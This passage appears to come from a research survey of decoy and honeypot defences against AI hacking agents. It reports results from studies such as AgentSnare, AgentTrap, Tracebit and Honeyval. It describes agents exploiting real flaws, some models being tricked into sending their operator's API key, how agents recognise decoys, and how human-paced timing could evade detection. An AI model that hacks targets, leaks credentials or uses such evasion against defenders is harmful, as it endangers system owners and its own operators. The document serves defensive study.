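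The delay alone does little to help a defender. If each action has a one in 500 chance of detection, 14 extra actions add less than three percentage points to the agent's exposure. The defender benefits more if the agent wrongly concludes that the attack doesn't work. However, a defender has to know about a flaw to fake a failed attack on it, and would usually do better to fix the flaw. False replies might be useful while the defender prepares a fix.

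### Decoys that adapt to the agent

Early decoys for AI agents were mostly fixed in advance. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes two of them. CHeaT planted fake credentials and time-wasting loops, and reportedly protected all eleven of its practice machines. Mantis lured agents to a decoy and fed them text that disrupted their work. Fixed decoys work less well on more recent models. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds on six models and found that, on average, they influenced less than a fifth of the agent's steps.

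*AgentSnare* generates decoy files and records as a hacking agent explores, keeping them consistent with what the agent has already seen. Across 15 web applications and four models, 49.9% of the agents' tool calls went to these decoys. The agents based 89.5% of their claims of success on decoy evidence, and none exploited a real target in three attempts.

In *AgentTrap* (October 2026), Wang, Yu and Sun got a much weaker result with a similar idea. They placed a fake page beside a real one that had an SQL injection flaw. The fake page adapted to the agent's requests and, once the agent seemed committed, displayed a message claiming that access required an API key, the secret code that lets a program use a paid service. A deceived agent would fetch its operator's key and send it. Eight agent programs, each with two models, made three attempts under each of four conditions.

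| Defence | Agent exploited the real flaw | Agent gave away its key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 runs | – |
| Fixed fake page | 44 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Adaptive page that asks for the key after three interactions | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| *AgentTrap* | 38 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

The success rate fell from 95.8% to 79.2%, so the agents still exploited the real flaw in about four out of five runs. Like the decoys in Ghifiardi's first test, the fake page was placed alongside a flaw that the agents could exploit. The six-run difference between *AgentTrap* and the fixed page could be chance. *AgentTrap* didn't consistently delay the agents the most, and the fixed page was a simple way to use up their time and tokens.

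All nine keys came from two of the eight programs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave away no keys in 18 runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave away three in 15 and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash six in 15. The Claude models often recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials, but they ran in different programs from the DeepSeek models, so the software may explain part of the gap. Unlike an ordinary decoy, a captured key might allow a model provider to find and close the attacker's account.

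Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports a larger effect from combining nine kinds of decoy. Seven models reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs with standard canaries, but in only 13 of 70 with all nine kinds added. Runs with the added decoys took 2.8 to 8.9 times as long. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight of its ten runs, while Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber never did. Tracebit has an interest in these results, but it concedes that more capable models are harder to deceive.

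### Will agents learn to recognise decoys?

Agents can already recognise many decoys when told what to look for. Cordeiro and colleagues found that agents briefed on known honeypots identified 97% of them, compared with 19% for the same agents without the briefing, and wrongly suspected a real service only 0.7% of the time. These honeypots were widely available, so a company's own decoys may be harder to spot. In *Honeyval*, Gemini CLI recognised more fakes than the other agents but flagged real applications at a similarly high rate, so its suspicions were unreliable.

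Checking for decoys takes the attacker time and extra steps. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, found that checks from outside caught only four of eight honeypots. A second check caught all of them, but only after the agent had broken in. By then the defender may already have an alert, so recognising the decoy saves the attacker money but may not keep the attack secret. The checks can also leave traces. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, cites an early honeypot-detection method that was detectable.

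The checks brought no advantage to agents with a one-dollar budget. With five dollars, agents that checked captured an average of 3.66 real machines, compared with 3.00 for the better of two simpler strategies. Each average comes from only three runs, in a lab set up so that the second check would work. Even so, checking may be worthwhile for an attacker with a reasonable budget.

Making agents suspect decoys can also help defenders. Tracebit found that signalling the possible presence of decoys cut full compromise from 20% to 3%. In its later study, a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys cut the number of runs in which four models reached an objective from 39 of 40 to two of 40. In *Honeyval*, however, a warning about honeypots had no consistent effect on agents' success against real applications. But its agents had only one target each, while Tracebit's could skip a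 suspicious target and look for another.

Researchers have tested imitation of human timing much less. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026), a study of agents that operate mobile apps, notes a lack of systematic research on detecting agents that behave neither like simple scripts nor quite like people. At a human operator's pace of ten actions an hour, an agent that takes 2,000 actions would need 200 hours instead of two. If each action still had a one in 500 chance of detection, even a defender who took four hours to respond would stop the agent 98% of the time.
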